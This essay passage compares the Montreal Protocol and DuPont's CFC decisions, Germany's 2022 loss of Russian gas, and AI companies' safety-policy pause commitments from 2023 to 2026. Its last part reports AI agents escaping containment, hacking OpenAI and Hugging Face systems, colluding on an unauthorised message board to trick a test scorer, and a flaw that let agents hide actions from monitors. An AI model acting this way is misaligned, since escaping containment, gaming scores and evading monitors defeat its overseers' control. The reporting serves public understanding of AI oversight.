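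A treaty of this kind needs enough members at the start to get past the tipping point. The Montreal Protocol could take effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of 1986 world consumption, had ratified it. In the example, a country that stayed out of a treaty of that size would lose about 13 and gain 10. The first countries to sign also knew they would not be bound until most of the others were.

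Barrett argued that outsiders had reason to believe the threat. If members had kept buying from non-members, factories would have moved abroad and undone the cuts, so enforcing the rules was in the members' own interest. The threat was not enough for poorer countries. China and India joined only after richer members agreed in 1990 to create a fund to pay the extra costs of switching. Every country has since ratified the treaty.

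The trade rules probably do less to explain why the United States acted. Barrett cites an official American estimate that the cuts would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it benefits of more than $1 trillion even if no other country took part. Most of the benefit came from preventing skin cancer deaths over more than a century, so the exact sum depends heavily on how one values those lives. Still, the estimated benefits exceeded the costs by so much that the United States had good reason to go first.

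### Profit and evidence in DuPont's decision

Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont supported controls largely because it expected to profit from them. By the mid-1980s the company was earning little from its main CFCs, which any large chemical producer could make. The substitutes required sophisticated engineering and hundreds of millions of dollars of investment, so fewer companies could compete and margins would be higher. But customers would buy the more expensive substitutes only if governments restricted CFCs. European producers were suspicious of DuPont's change of mind in 1986 and feared it had already made a breakthrough.

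Michael Parr, a DuPont manager, later said in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker* that companies in this industry "make money at the beginning and the end of a life cycle". A cap on production raises the price of the old chemical while it is still sold and creates a market for the new one.

The companies replied that they had "followed the science" and acted once the uncertainty was small enough. The timing gives them some support. DuPont fought the EPA's proposal in 1980, even though CFCs were already a poor business. It changed its position only after its own scientists ran the models, and called for a complete phase-out only after the Ozone Trends Panel reported. If it had wanted a ban mainly to sell substitutes, it would have had less reason to stop developing them in the early 1980s or to ask for a decades-long transition.

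DuPont also changed its mind in 1986 because Steed believed that strict American controls were inevitable unless the industry acted. American companies had lost sales to Europeans under the spray can ban, and controls in one country would have had the same effect, whereas a treaty would bind their competitors too. The new evidence and the threat of regulation probably explain when DuPont changed its position, and the prospect of profit explains why it did not fight much harder. The promise gave the senators something to hold the company to, but it seems to have had the least influence, and it had not stopped DuPont from abandoning its research on substitutes.

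### The chlorine that remains

The ozone layer recovers slowly after CFC production stops, because CFCs last for decades or centuries in the air and old refrigerators, air conditioners and foams keep leaking them. *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy* estimates that these leaks could delay the ozone hole's recovery by up to six years.

The 2022 UN assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, according to the UN's weather agency (WMO, *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*). The full version of its successor, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), is due at the end of 2026. Cassella (2026), in *NASA Confirms*, reports that scientists now give a later date for the Antarctic hole, which could recover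 by the 2070s if countries keep to the treaty.

The ozone hole still varies a lot with the weather. In September 2026 an unusually strong polar vortex helped it grow to 10.5 million square miles, and over the season it was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. Chlorine from these chemicals in the Antarctic stratosphere had fallen by about a third since 2000. Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research, estimated that the hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if chlorine had still been at its 2000 level.

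The growth in CFCs during the years of waiting would have taken decades to undo, by a rough calculation. The amounts of the two main gases, CFC-11 and CFC-12, in the air about doubled between 1974 and 1987. Once emissions stop, a gas with an average lifetime of *L* years takes *L* × ln 2 years, or about 0.69*L*, to fall by half. CFC-11 lasts about 50 years on average and CFC-12 about 100, so if all emissions had stopped in 1987, returning to 1974 levels would have taken about 35 years for CFC-11 and 70 for CFC-12. Recovery means a return to the ozone levels of 1980, so if emissions had stopped by the late 1970s, there might hardly have been an ozone hole.

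Nobody could have stopped that fast, because people needed refrigeration and many uses had no good substitute. DuPont acting alone would also have achieved much less, since its competitors could have replaced some of its output. The avoidable part of the delay is easier to see in the research on substitutes. If the industry's five-year estimate was right, continuing that research through the early 1980s could have produced substitutes by about 1986. Instead, DuPont had to resume the work then. The world was making roughly a million tonnes of CFCs a year, so a five-year delay allowed up to five million more tonnes. Manufacturers would have made some of that anyway, because few customers would have paid for substitutes without regulation.

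After the phase-out, CFC-11 emissions rose unexpectedly in the 2010s, although countries were reporting almost no production. *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions* estimates that ten years of unreported production for foam would delay the ozone hole's recovery by a few years. Scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions later fell. The source could be traced because CFCs show up in air samples taken far from the factory, but a country that broke an AI treaty would leave no such trace.

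The treaty also exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw materials for other products. Negotiators assumed that very little would escape and that this use would decline. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes a study in *Nature Communications* which found that the use grew by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024, and that about 3.6 percent leaked, compared with the 0.5 percent once assumed. The study estimated that leaks at current rates could delay recovery at middle latitudes by about seven years, to 2073. That date appears to rest on a different measure of recovery from the UN's 2040. Governments can still prevent the delay by closing the exemption.

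## Germany's dependence on Russian gas in 2022

In 2022 Germany lost its largest supplier of natural gas within about three months, on dates that Russia chose, whereas manufacturers that used CFCs had years to switch to substitutes on a timetable that governments set. That spring, Germans had argued about whether to stop buying Russian gas in response to the invasion of Ukraine. The chancellor and many industry leaders said that stopping at once would shut down whole industries, while a group of economists thought the country could bear the cost. Russia then cut off the gas, so both predictions can be checked, though only roughly, because the cut was spread over the summer.

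### Sixteen years of warnings

Germany produced only about 5 percent of the gas it used. It had once bought the rest in roughly equal parts from Russia, Norway and the Netherlands, according to OSW (2022), a research institute in Warsaw. Then Dutch supplies declined, and in 2011 the Nord Stream 1 pipeline began carrying Russian gas to Germany under the Baltic Sea. By 2020 Russia supplied 55 percent of Germany's gas imports. About half of German homes used gas for heating, and gas provided 31.2 percent of industry's energy, according to Destatis' *Facts on gas supply* (2022). Chemical companies also needed it as a raw material. Germany had no terminal for liquefied natural gas (LNG), gas chilled into a liquid so that ships can carry it.

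In January 2006 Russia cut off gas to Ukraine in a dispute over prices, and European politicians concluded that they had to find other suppliers. In October 2006 Vladimir Putin told Chancellor Angela Merkel that Nord Stream would make Germany Europe's largest gas hub, according to the Japan Times (2022). Poland and Ukraine objected that the pipeline would let Russia cut off Ukraine without affecting the European Union (EU). Russia cut off Ukraine again in the winter of 2009, as Prospect notes. Even after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, Germany did not reduce its gas cooperation with Moscow, according to the Sobieski Institute, a Polish think tank. In 2015 companies agreed to build a second Baltic pipeline, Nord Stream 2.

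German governments hoped that trade would improve relations with Russia, a policy that *German-Russian Gas Relations* (2017) calls "rapprochement through interdependence". OSW attributes Germany's dependence to two mistaken beliefs: that Russia needed Germany as much as Germany needed Russia, and that Russia was a reliable supplier. Russia's gas disputes with Ukraine did little to weaken these beliefs. Anyone who blamed the route through Ukraine could see a pipeline that avoided the country as the solution, even though it increased Germany's dependence on Russia.

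### The argument of March 2022

On 7 March 2022, eleven days after the invasion, Bachmann, Baqaee and seven colleagues (2022) estimated in *Was wäre, wenn...?* that an immediate stop to Russian energy imports would cost Germany between 0.5 and 3 percent of gross domestic product (GDP) in the short run. The pandemic had cost 4.5 percent in 2020. They expected Germany to replace Russian oil and coal easily, but not the gas. They assumed that even with a little more liquefied natural gas (LNG), and with some power stations burning coal instead, all other users would have to manage with 30 percent less gas. If Germany wanted an embargo, they advised starting early so that people could use the summer to adapt.

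One of the nine, Moritz Schularick, argued for an immediate embargo. In ZEW's *A Debate Between Economists Moritz Schularick and Achim Wambach* (2022), he accepted a loss of 3 percent, or around €120 billion. Others expected much worse. In *Germany's Energy Fiasco* (2022), the economist Hans-Werner Sinn predicted "economic chaos". Martin Brudermüller, the head of the chemical company BASF, asked, "Do we knowingly want to destroy our entire economy?" Studies funded by trade unions and business associations put the loss at 6 to 12 percent of GDP.

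Chancellor Olaf Scholz sided with industry, and Germany kept buying Russian gas. In a television interview on 27 March, transcribed in *Bundeskanzler Olaf Scholz during Anne Will Show on German TV* (2022), he said that entire branches of industry would have to shut down if the imports stopped overnight. He called it "irresponsible" to rely on mathematical models that he said did not really work. He also asked where the replacement gas would flow, and whether the pipelines and terminals could carry enough if every other country was looking for gas too.

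### How substitution determines the loss

Both sides agreed that Germany would have less gas, but they disagreed about how easily people could do without it. Suppose ten factories each use 10 units of gas. Two each make fertiliser worth 20, and the other eight each make machinery worth 120, for a total of 1,000. The country then loses 20 units of gas. If every factory loses a fifth of its gas and needs as much per product as before, total output falls by 200, or 20 percent. If the two fertiliser factories close instead and farmers buy imported fertiliser, output falls by only 40, or 4 percent, even though no factory has become more efficient.

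Economists summarise these possibilities in one number, the elasticity of substitution, σ. With a σ of 0.1, a 10 percent rise in the relative price of gas makes the economy use about 1 percent less gas relative to everything else. Let α be the share of gas in the economy's costs, about 1 percent in Germany, and let *g* be the fraction of the gas that remains. In the simplest version of the economists' model, output as a fraction of its old level is

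[α*g*^(−*k*) + (1 − α)]^(−1/*k*), where *k* = (1 − σ)/σ

| Ease of substitution (σ) | Output lost with 20% less gas | Output lost with 30% less gas |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (none) | 20% | 30% |
| 0.04 | 4.6% | 15.3% |
| 0.05 | 2.7% | 11.3% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 2.3% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.4% |

Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023), in *The Power of Substitution*, stress how much even a little flexibility helps. With 20 percent less gas, raising σ, the elasticity of substitution, from 0 to 0.05 reduces the loss from 20 percent to 2.7 percent. But with the 30 percent shortfall assumed in the original estimate, the same σ still gives a loss of 11.3 percent. François Geerolf centred his criticism on this in *The "Baqaee-Farhi approach" and a Russian gas embargo*. The economists had used 0.1 for their upper estimate, but in a review of earlier studies, a quarter of the estimates for gas were about 0.05 or lower.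 If those low estimates were right, the pessimists' figures were reasonable.

Geerolf also calculated that, with a σ of 0.1, the price of gas would have to rise about 35-fold to cut its use by 30 percent. He found it hard to believe that GDP would then fall by only 2.3 percent. High prices would force energy-intensive companies to close, leaving their workers and machines idle, and households would spend less on other things. The economist James Hamilton, in a published comment on the 2023 paper, likewise noted that the simple model assumes all other workers and machines stay in use, which nearly rules out a recession.

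These are good objections to the precision of the March estimate, but they don't show that the loss would have been large. σ could also have been above 0.1, and it rises with time. A glassworks that cannot switch its furnace from gas to oil overnight may be able to do so in a few months. The size of the shortfall matters just as much. With a σ of 0.05, finding enough gas elsewhere to cut the shortfall from 30 to 20 percent would avoid three-quarters of the loss. A product's small share of total spending is a poor guide to the harm from losing it, whether the product is gas or an AI system that a company relies on.

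### What happened when the gas stopped

Russia started to withhold gas before the war. In the summer of 2021 its state gas company, Gazprom, kept Germany's largest storage site almost empty. In June 2022 it reduced the flow through Nord Stream 1 to 40 percent of capacity, then to 20 percent, and at the end of August it stopped the flow. Four weeks later, underwater explosions destroyed the pipeline.

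In their 2023 paper with Georg Zachmann, Moll and Schularick partly assess the March estimate they had helped write, but the paper's main figures come from public statistics. Between July 2022 and March 2023, Germany lost Russian gas equal to 41 percent of its usual consumption. Extra imports from other countries supplied 33 percent, about half of it from Norway. People and companies also used 20 percent less gas, which left some to store. Industry cut its use by 26 percent and households by 17 percent. Power stations saved almost nothing, because many French nuclear reactors were out of service and a drought had reduced hydropower.

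Germany also built LNG terminals quickly. The first, at Wilhelmshaven, opened on 17 December 2022, less than ten months after the invasion. Companies had discussed building one there since the mid-2010s. It opened too late to make much difference that winter. German terminals supplied only about 3 percent of normal consumption, and most of the new LNG came through Belgium, the Netherlands and France.

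German GDP grew by nearly 2 percent in 2022, shrank by 0.4 percent in the last quarter and then stagnated. The March estimate compared output with what it would have been without a cut-off, so these figures cannot confirm it exactly. But a loss of 12 percent would mean that GDP would otherwise have grown by about 12 percent. Output in energy-intensive industries such as chemicals, metals and paper fell by close to 20 percent. These industries made up about a sixth of industrial production, and output in the rest of industry fell only slightly. BASF made much less ammonia in Germany and imported it instead, including from its own plant in the United States, much as the farmers in the example did with fertiliser.

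GDP understates what Germans lost, because it does not count the extra money they paid foreign suppliers. Germany's gas imports cost €39 billion in all of 2021 and €61 billion in the first ten months of 2022, even though it bought less gas, according to OSW's *Germany* (2023). Wages after inflation fell more in 2022 than in any other year since records began in 1950.

The government absorbed part of the cost. In autumn 2022 it authorised up to €200 billion of borrowing for energy relief, though it spent much less once prices fell. It also nationalised Uniper, the largest gas importer, which was losing billions by buying replacement gas at market prices. The main relief scheme for households preserved the incentive to save gas, which such schemes often weaken. For a household using 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year, a price rise from 5 to 25 cents would raise the bill from €500 to €2,500. Capping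 the price at 12 cents would cut the bill to €1,200, but the household would then save only 12 cents for each kilowatt-hour it didn't use. Germany instead gave such a household a credit of €1,040, based on its past use, which cut the bill to €1,460 and still let it save 25 cents per kilowatt-hour. The scheme began only in early 2023, however, so it explains little of the fall in gas use in 2022.

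### Why industry expected a collapse

The industry leaders were largely right about their own companies, because energy-intensive production did fall sharply. They were wrong to expect the damage to spread down the supply chain, from glass to bottles to medicines, and bring down the rest of industry. An engineer who knows that a furnace cannot run without gas can easily overlook that customers who can import the same product can keep operating without it.

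Business leaders also had an interest in making the dependence look unbreakable. Their companies had invested heavily on the expectation of cheap Russian gas, and an embargo would have cut off that supply. BASF said in March that its main site could keep running on half its normal gas supply, and it repeated this to investors in July. The economist Tarek Hassan, also commenting on the 2023 paper, examined what 190 German companies told their investors. In the third quarter of 2022, gas supply accounted for about 2 percent of their mentions of risk, compared with almost 8 percent for inflation. Concern about gas supply was heavily concentrated among utilities and makers of basic materials.

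Moll and colleagues think politicians gave these companies too much influence. The studies that predicted enormous losses also made every estimate seem uncertain, so officials could set them all aside. One of Scholz's senior advisers said the government could never determine whether the effect would be 2 percent or 10. But Germany's central bank, which had no gas contracts to protect, also predicted a loss of about 5 percent. Officials had no one to ask who knew both how a chemical plant worked and how the whole economy would adapt, but the companies at least knew the plants.

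### Weather, timing and lasting damage

Moll and colleagues calculate that the weather accounted for less than 13 percent of the gas Germany saved in 2022, although many people credited the country's escape to a mild winter. They report that the average temperature that winter was 2.9°C, slightly colder than the average of the previous four. Germany also had bad luck. Nuclear power and hydropower were in short supply, and a fire in June closed a large American LNG plant for eight months.

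A more serious objection is that Russia cut the gas in stages, giving Germany the spring and summer to fill its storage. An embargo in April would have allowed much less preparation. Germany ended the winter with about 160 terawatt-hours (TWh) of gas in storage, out of a capacity of 246 TWh. It had imported about 100 TWh of Russian gas since April. Without that gas, it would still have had about 60 TWh, so Moll and colleagues conclude that it could have managed an April embargo too.

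The margin was smaller than this suggests. By their own figures, a year as cold as 2021 would have raised consumption by about 61 TWh, which would have used up all the gas left after an April embargo. People would probably have saved more as storage ran down, and prices would have risen earlier. Still, nobody in March 2022 knew what the winter would be like, so a government could reasonably have wanted a larger reserve. The calculation shows that the embargo Scholz rejected would probably have been bearable, but it does not show that the embargo was safe.

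Geerolf had also warned that factories that closed might never reopen, and later events support him better here. BASF announced in February 2023 that it would permanently close one of the two ammonia plants at its main site. Output in energy-intensive industries had not returned to its pre-war level by 2025. Much of the reduction in industrial gas use also lasted. IEEFA, an energy research institute, found that industry used 21 percent less gas in 2024 than in 2021. The German economy as a whole shrank in 2023 and 2024 before growing slightly in 2025. Higher interest rates and competition from China also hurt German industry in those years, and it is hard to separate their effects from those of losing cheap gas. The March estimate covered only about the first year, so it could be right even if the lasting cost was much larger.

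Much of this damage, however, makes little difference to the decision Germany faced in March 2022. Russia ended the supply a few months later, so an embargo would mainly have brought the losses forward. Those losses would have been a strong reason against an embargo only if Russia would otherwise have kept supplying gas.

The break with Russia has lasted. Russia's share of the EU's gas imports fell from 45 percent in 2021 to 12 percent in 2025, and in January 2026 the EU adopted a gradual ban on the rest. But Germany mostly switched suppliers rather than fuels. Gas still supplied 27 percent of its energy in 2025, the same share as in 2021.

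### Bidding for the same cargoes

Scholz was right to ask what would happen if everyone looked for new gas at once, because most of Europe did so in the summer of 2022. LNG plants around the world had little spare capacity, so Europeans could get more LNG only by outbidding other buyers. EU rules also required countries to fill their storage before winter. The European benchmark gas price rose from below €20 per megawatt-hour at the start of 2021 to about €340 in late August 2022.

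Countries looking for a way out therefore competed for new supplies, since each one that bought more LNG raised the price for the others. Saving gas had the opposite effect. The EU used 18 percent less gas between July 2022 and March 2023 than in earlier years, and countries that had never relied much on Russia saved as well. Pipelines carried the gas they did not use to the countries that needed it most, particularly Germany. By October 2022, Europe had so much gas in storage that LNG tankers were queuing off its coasts, unable to unload.

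Asia's LNG imports fell from 273 million tonnes in 2021 to 252 million in 2022. China accounted for 16 million tonnes of the drop. Moll and colleagues say it is hard to tell how much of the fall was due to high prices and how much to weak demand after the pandemic.

High prices did more obvious harm in poorer countries. In July 2022 Pakistan sought ten cargoes of LNG and received no offers. Some of its long-term suppliers had already failed to deliver promised cargoes, at a time when they could sell the gas for far more elsewhere. Bangladesh stopped buying LNG on the open market that month because it could not afford the price, and resumed in early 2023. Both countries rationed electricity, and factories and homes went without power for hours a day. Estimates of what it cost Germany to give up Russian gas do not include these harms.

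## AI companies' promises to pause, 2023 to 2026

Starting in 2023, some AI companies published promises to hold back any model that became too dangerous for its safeguards. In 2026 their models began to behave in ways that alarmed the companies, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, twice paused much of its most advanced training, once for two weeks and once for eleven days. By then Anthropic had loosened a promise that might have required a far longer pause.

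### Anthropic rewrites its promise

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The company promised not to train or release models with certain dangerous capabilities until it had matching protections, and to pause if its models' capabilities advanced faster than its protections. The policy grouped these requirements into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3, for example, covered models that might help novices make chemical or biological weapons. It required better security against theft of the model and stronger defences against jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's safeguards.

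Karnofsky, who had developed the general idea with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. He led the writing of version 3 of the policy, which the company released early in 2026. In a personal essay, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he recalled hoping that such policies would lead companies to build safeguards sooner, because missing their own published standard would be embarrassing. He also hoped that regulators could later adopt the measures that worked, and that people would come to agree more about the risks. He wrote that a long voluntary pause was never one of his main goals.

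The promise also had an escape clause from the beginning. In 2023 METR advised developers to use such a clause only after trying everything else, and then to tell their staff, their boards and the authorities that their work was no longer safe. Anthropic reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But Karnofsky admitted that people could easily think Anthropic had bound itself to pause alone, and that the company was responsible for that impression.

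The policy changed what Anthropic built. In May 2025 the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk of weapons advice was low, so it put the ASL-3 protections into effect. Defending a model against jailbreaks takes work from many departments that have other priorities, and Karnofsky believed Anthropic would not have done it as well without a written requirement. He was less sure that the effort had been worth it. He also thought the security rules had drawn attention away from duller improvements that might have mattered more.

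ASL-4 was much more demanding. People at Anthropic generally understood it to require protecting models from theft by state-backed hackers, and the company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would reach the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that protection in that time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so tightly that it would have a similar effect.

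Karnofsky did not think Anthropic should do this alone, because its rivals would probably carry on and he doubted that its example would persuade governments to act. Nine months after the company adopted the ASL-3 protections, a well-funded randomised trial and much other work had not produced compelling evidence that the risk was high. He expected a long period in which companies could neither show that their models were safe nor convince outsiders that they were dangerous. A company that paused during that time might seem to be raising a false alarm. He also felt that the old rules distorted Anthropic's risk assessments, because the people making them knew what a finding of danger would trigger.

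Version 3 relies less on firm requirements and more on published risk reports, a roadmap of safety goals and outside review. Karnofsky thought that pausing alone to raise the alarm might one day be Anthropic's best option, but he did not want the company to commit to it in advance.

Critics reply that Anthropic loosened the promise just as its trigger came near. The timing supports them, since the company's leaders thought it might reach ASL-4 capabilities within two years, and Karnofsky could see that complying would probably mean pausing. A promise to pause only matters when pausing would hurt the company, so a company that can rewrite the promise at that point has given up very little freedom. Critics also worry that vaguer policies leave more room for wishful thinking.

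Karnofsky partly accepted that worry, but answered that people are bad at predicting which measures will help. He argued that a rigid promise can tie a company to expensive precautions that do little for safety and turn people against safety work in general. He asked readers to judge the changes on their merits, and denied that any recent event had prompted them. His argument gives good reasons to think the old rule was badly designed, but it does not help anyone who overestimated the chance that Anthropic would pause at that point and planned accordingly.

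A proposal for retroactive if-then commitments is meant to stop companies from moving their triggers. Developers would ask what they would have promised several years ago, and then keep that promise today. Someone writing in 2020 might have said that developers should pause if an AI deceived people or pretended to share its trainers' aims. AI models have since done both, or come close. Developers would therefore pause at least until safety researchers agreed on the right protections and companies had put them fully in place. Under the proposal, developers would restrict a system when it looked potentially dangerous, so it wouldn't much matter whether a model had definitely crossed the line.

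The exercise is a good way to notice that standards have slipped. It is less reliable as a rule to follow, because whoever writes the imaginary promise already knows which warning signs have appeared and can choose them as triggers. People in 2020 also knew little about the systems they were imagining, so their promises might have been as badly designed as Karnofsky thought Anthropic's were. And if the pause can end only when safety researchers agree, it might never end.

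### What the promises say about rivals

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares such policies, including their conditions for halting development. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI will not release a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches "Critical", the company must also have sufficient safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

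The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it did not add much to the overall risk. It would also keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's. Google DeepMind's February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework has a broader exception. It treats some protections as recommendations for the whole industry, since they do little good if only one developer adopts them, and Google DeepMind's own adoption may depend on what others do. This exception could apply merely because rivals have not made similar promises, even if none has released a dangerous system.

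These clauses are reasonable for each company, but they cannot start a joint pause. Suppose three companies each promise to pause if the other two do. All three keep their promises if they all pause, but also if they all carry on. For a joint pause to start, one company has to pause first or all three have to pause together.

### The warning signs of 2026

Most of the year's warning signs came from agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model for long tasks that failed in new ways when staff tried it. The usual tests had not caught the problem, so OpenAI suspended access and wrote new tests.

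The main warning sign came from a test of hacking skills at OpenAI that same month. Agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a total of six days' work at OpenAI's offices to find out why they did it. According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately had used an unauthorised message board and spent days trying to trick the software that scored the test. Fortune (2026) reported that Redwood Research, the safety group where Greenblatt works, saw this as misbehaviour in pursuit of a higher score rather than part of a longer-term scheme.

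The attack injured nobody and did little economic damage, so people could draw different conclusions from it. OpenAI called it a "warning shot". One of the investigators agreed in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, and added that it might be the last one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic worried that within 6 to 12 months, a group of more capable agents with the same faults might be able to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The incident does not prove that AI systems plot against people, but agents that only pursue a higher score can still do great harm if they are capable enough and nobody can contain them.

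Anthropic had similar, though less severe, problems. It reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its hacking tests and found three incidents in which its models had reached real systems outside the test. Two affected companies had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article in the Beijing newspaper 北京商报. One model, Mythos 5, continued to treat its environment as a simulation after encountering evidence that it was on the live internet.

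One written trigger was also met. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its new model Astra had reached the Critical threshold for hacking. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's framework required stronger safeguards at this level but did not forbid a release, and Astra was on sale by 11 September. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that heavy demand had led OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. An if-then commitment can therefore work as written without stopping a release. Whether this release was safe depends on how good the safeguards were, and OpenAI judged them itself.

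### OpenAI pauses twice

Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models on research tasks that let them execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It soon restored a restricted way to execute code, then reviewed the tasks one by one to decide which could safely resume.

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed a further two-week pause, this time in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model improves by trial and error, on the newest models the company intended to release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it did smaller ones to see how the models behaved. Many tasks involving Astra remained suspended until the company could move them to more secure systems, starting with safety research.

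OpenAI said that this had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. It also began to monitor far more of what its models did during training and testing. This monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it checked. Staff were expected to pause the activity if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of a serious alert. The monitors partly rely on the reasoning that models write down as they work. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research showing that this reasoning does not always reflect a model's real aims, a risk that OpenAI acknowledged.

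OpenAI also began to rewrite its *Preparedness Framework*, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Much of the framework dated from 2023, when the dangers were mostly theoretical. Like Anthropic, OpenAI revised its rules as the danger came closer, but it did so by adding requirements during training.

Anthropic argued at first that it did not need to pause, because its safeguards already prevented the kind of misbehaviour that had led OpenAI to pause. It cited a 186-page risk report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that neither company was stopping altogether. After reviewing its own incidents, Anthropic suspended non-essential training, froze the setup of some reinforcement learning environments and moved about 150 product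 engineers to security and reliability work, 北京商报 reported.

OpenAI's second pause followed another escape. On 20 September, a research model in training gained limited internet access and sent a question to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

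OpenAI considered this less serious than the earlier incidents, but it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, and stopped running them with tools. ChatGPT and the service through which other companies use its models kept running. On 25 September OpenAI announced that it would restart the paused work "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). It also expected to have to pause again. Three days later it delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, an updated model that had become more persistent in completing tasks. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

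Before restarting training, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found several previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed, and training resumed on 1 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI abandoned the run in which the model had escaped and planned a new one with more work on the model's behaviour. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes the new defences.

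The pause led to lasting changes, which OpenAI set out in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 summarised the new rules in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI now trains frontier models without internet access because it does not think it can yet rely on their good behaviour alone. Its strongest models keep testing the barriers. A model must pass one safety review before staff use it in their ordinary work and another before public release. If the evidence of safety falls short, OpenAI may stop the training or withhold the model. It hopes eventually to base such decisions on safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls these an "aspirational north star".

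A new central system can also halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop, and does so if the system itself breaks down, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*. This would have made a large difference on 20 September, when the model ran for hours after a person had seen the alert. But somebody still has to know that something is wrong and decide to stop the model. In a trial review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had since fixed every flaw affecting the safeguards it uses in practice, but they had not checked the repairs, according to Reuters.

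### What a short pause shows about a long one

The two pauses are evidence against the view that an AI company will never stop. OpenAI accepted expensive delays after incidents that had caused little damage, and it paused the second time within days of a fairly minor incident. It now also has better tools for stopping and staff who have practised using them.

A pause of eleven days barely affects a company's position, however. A company 100 days ahead of its nearest rival would still be 89 days ahead after an eleven-day pause, but 265 days behind after a year's pause, if the rival kept working at the same speed. OpenAI also kept earning money by selling its existing models throughout its pause. In a long pause, its products would gradually become outdated while it went on paying for staff and computers, and its investors might lose patience.

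OpenAI also had a definite task each time, which was to find weaknesses in its containment, repair them and test the result. It is much harder to learn why the agents misbehaved and whether new training would prevent it. METR thought a full independent investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR did not publish even its brief investigation until 26 August, after the two-week pause had ended. A company that paused until it had a convincing answer could not know in advance how long the pause would last, so its leaders would find the pause much harder to approve.

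Companies are most likely to pause when they have little to lose by it, so two successes out of two are weak evidence about whether they would pause when they had a lot to lose. The run that OpenAI kept on hold after the first pause is somewhat better evidence, because it was the company's largest planned piece of reinforcement learning and had no fixed start date. The company continued smaller runs in the meantime.

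Outsiders also could not make OpenAI pause or keep it from restarting. Siddiqui compared its assurances to a pinkie promise. A committee of the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation is supposed to be able to halt releases. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring as a commercial company, called the July incident the most significant test yet of this power. The group considered the restructuring a major loss for the public but was glad that the nonprofit had kept the power to halt releases. However, the committee answers to the same organisation, so it is a weaker check than a regulator would be.

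Another argument is that a long pause by a careful company would do harm. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) that the best reason to keep training smarter models quickly was the need to defend against other people's AI. Powerful models could protect infrastructure and stop rogue agents as they act. This argument is much stronger against one company stopping alone than against everyone stopping, because if everyone stopped there would be fewer dangerous new models to defend against. Pachocki warned that the argument must not become "an excuse for recklessness".

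### Calls for a slowdown that rivals would share

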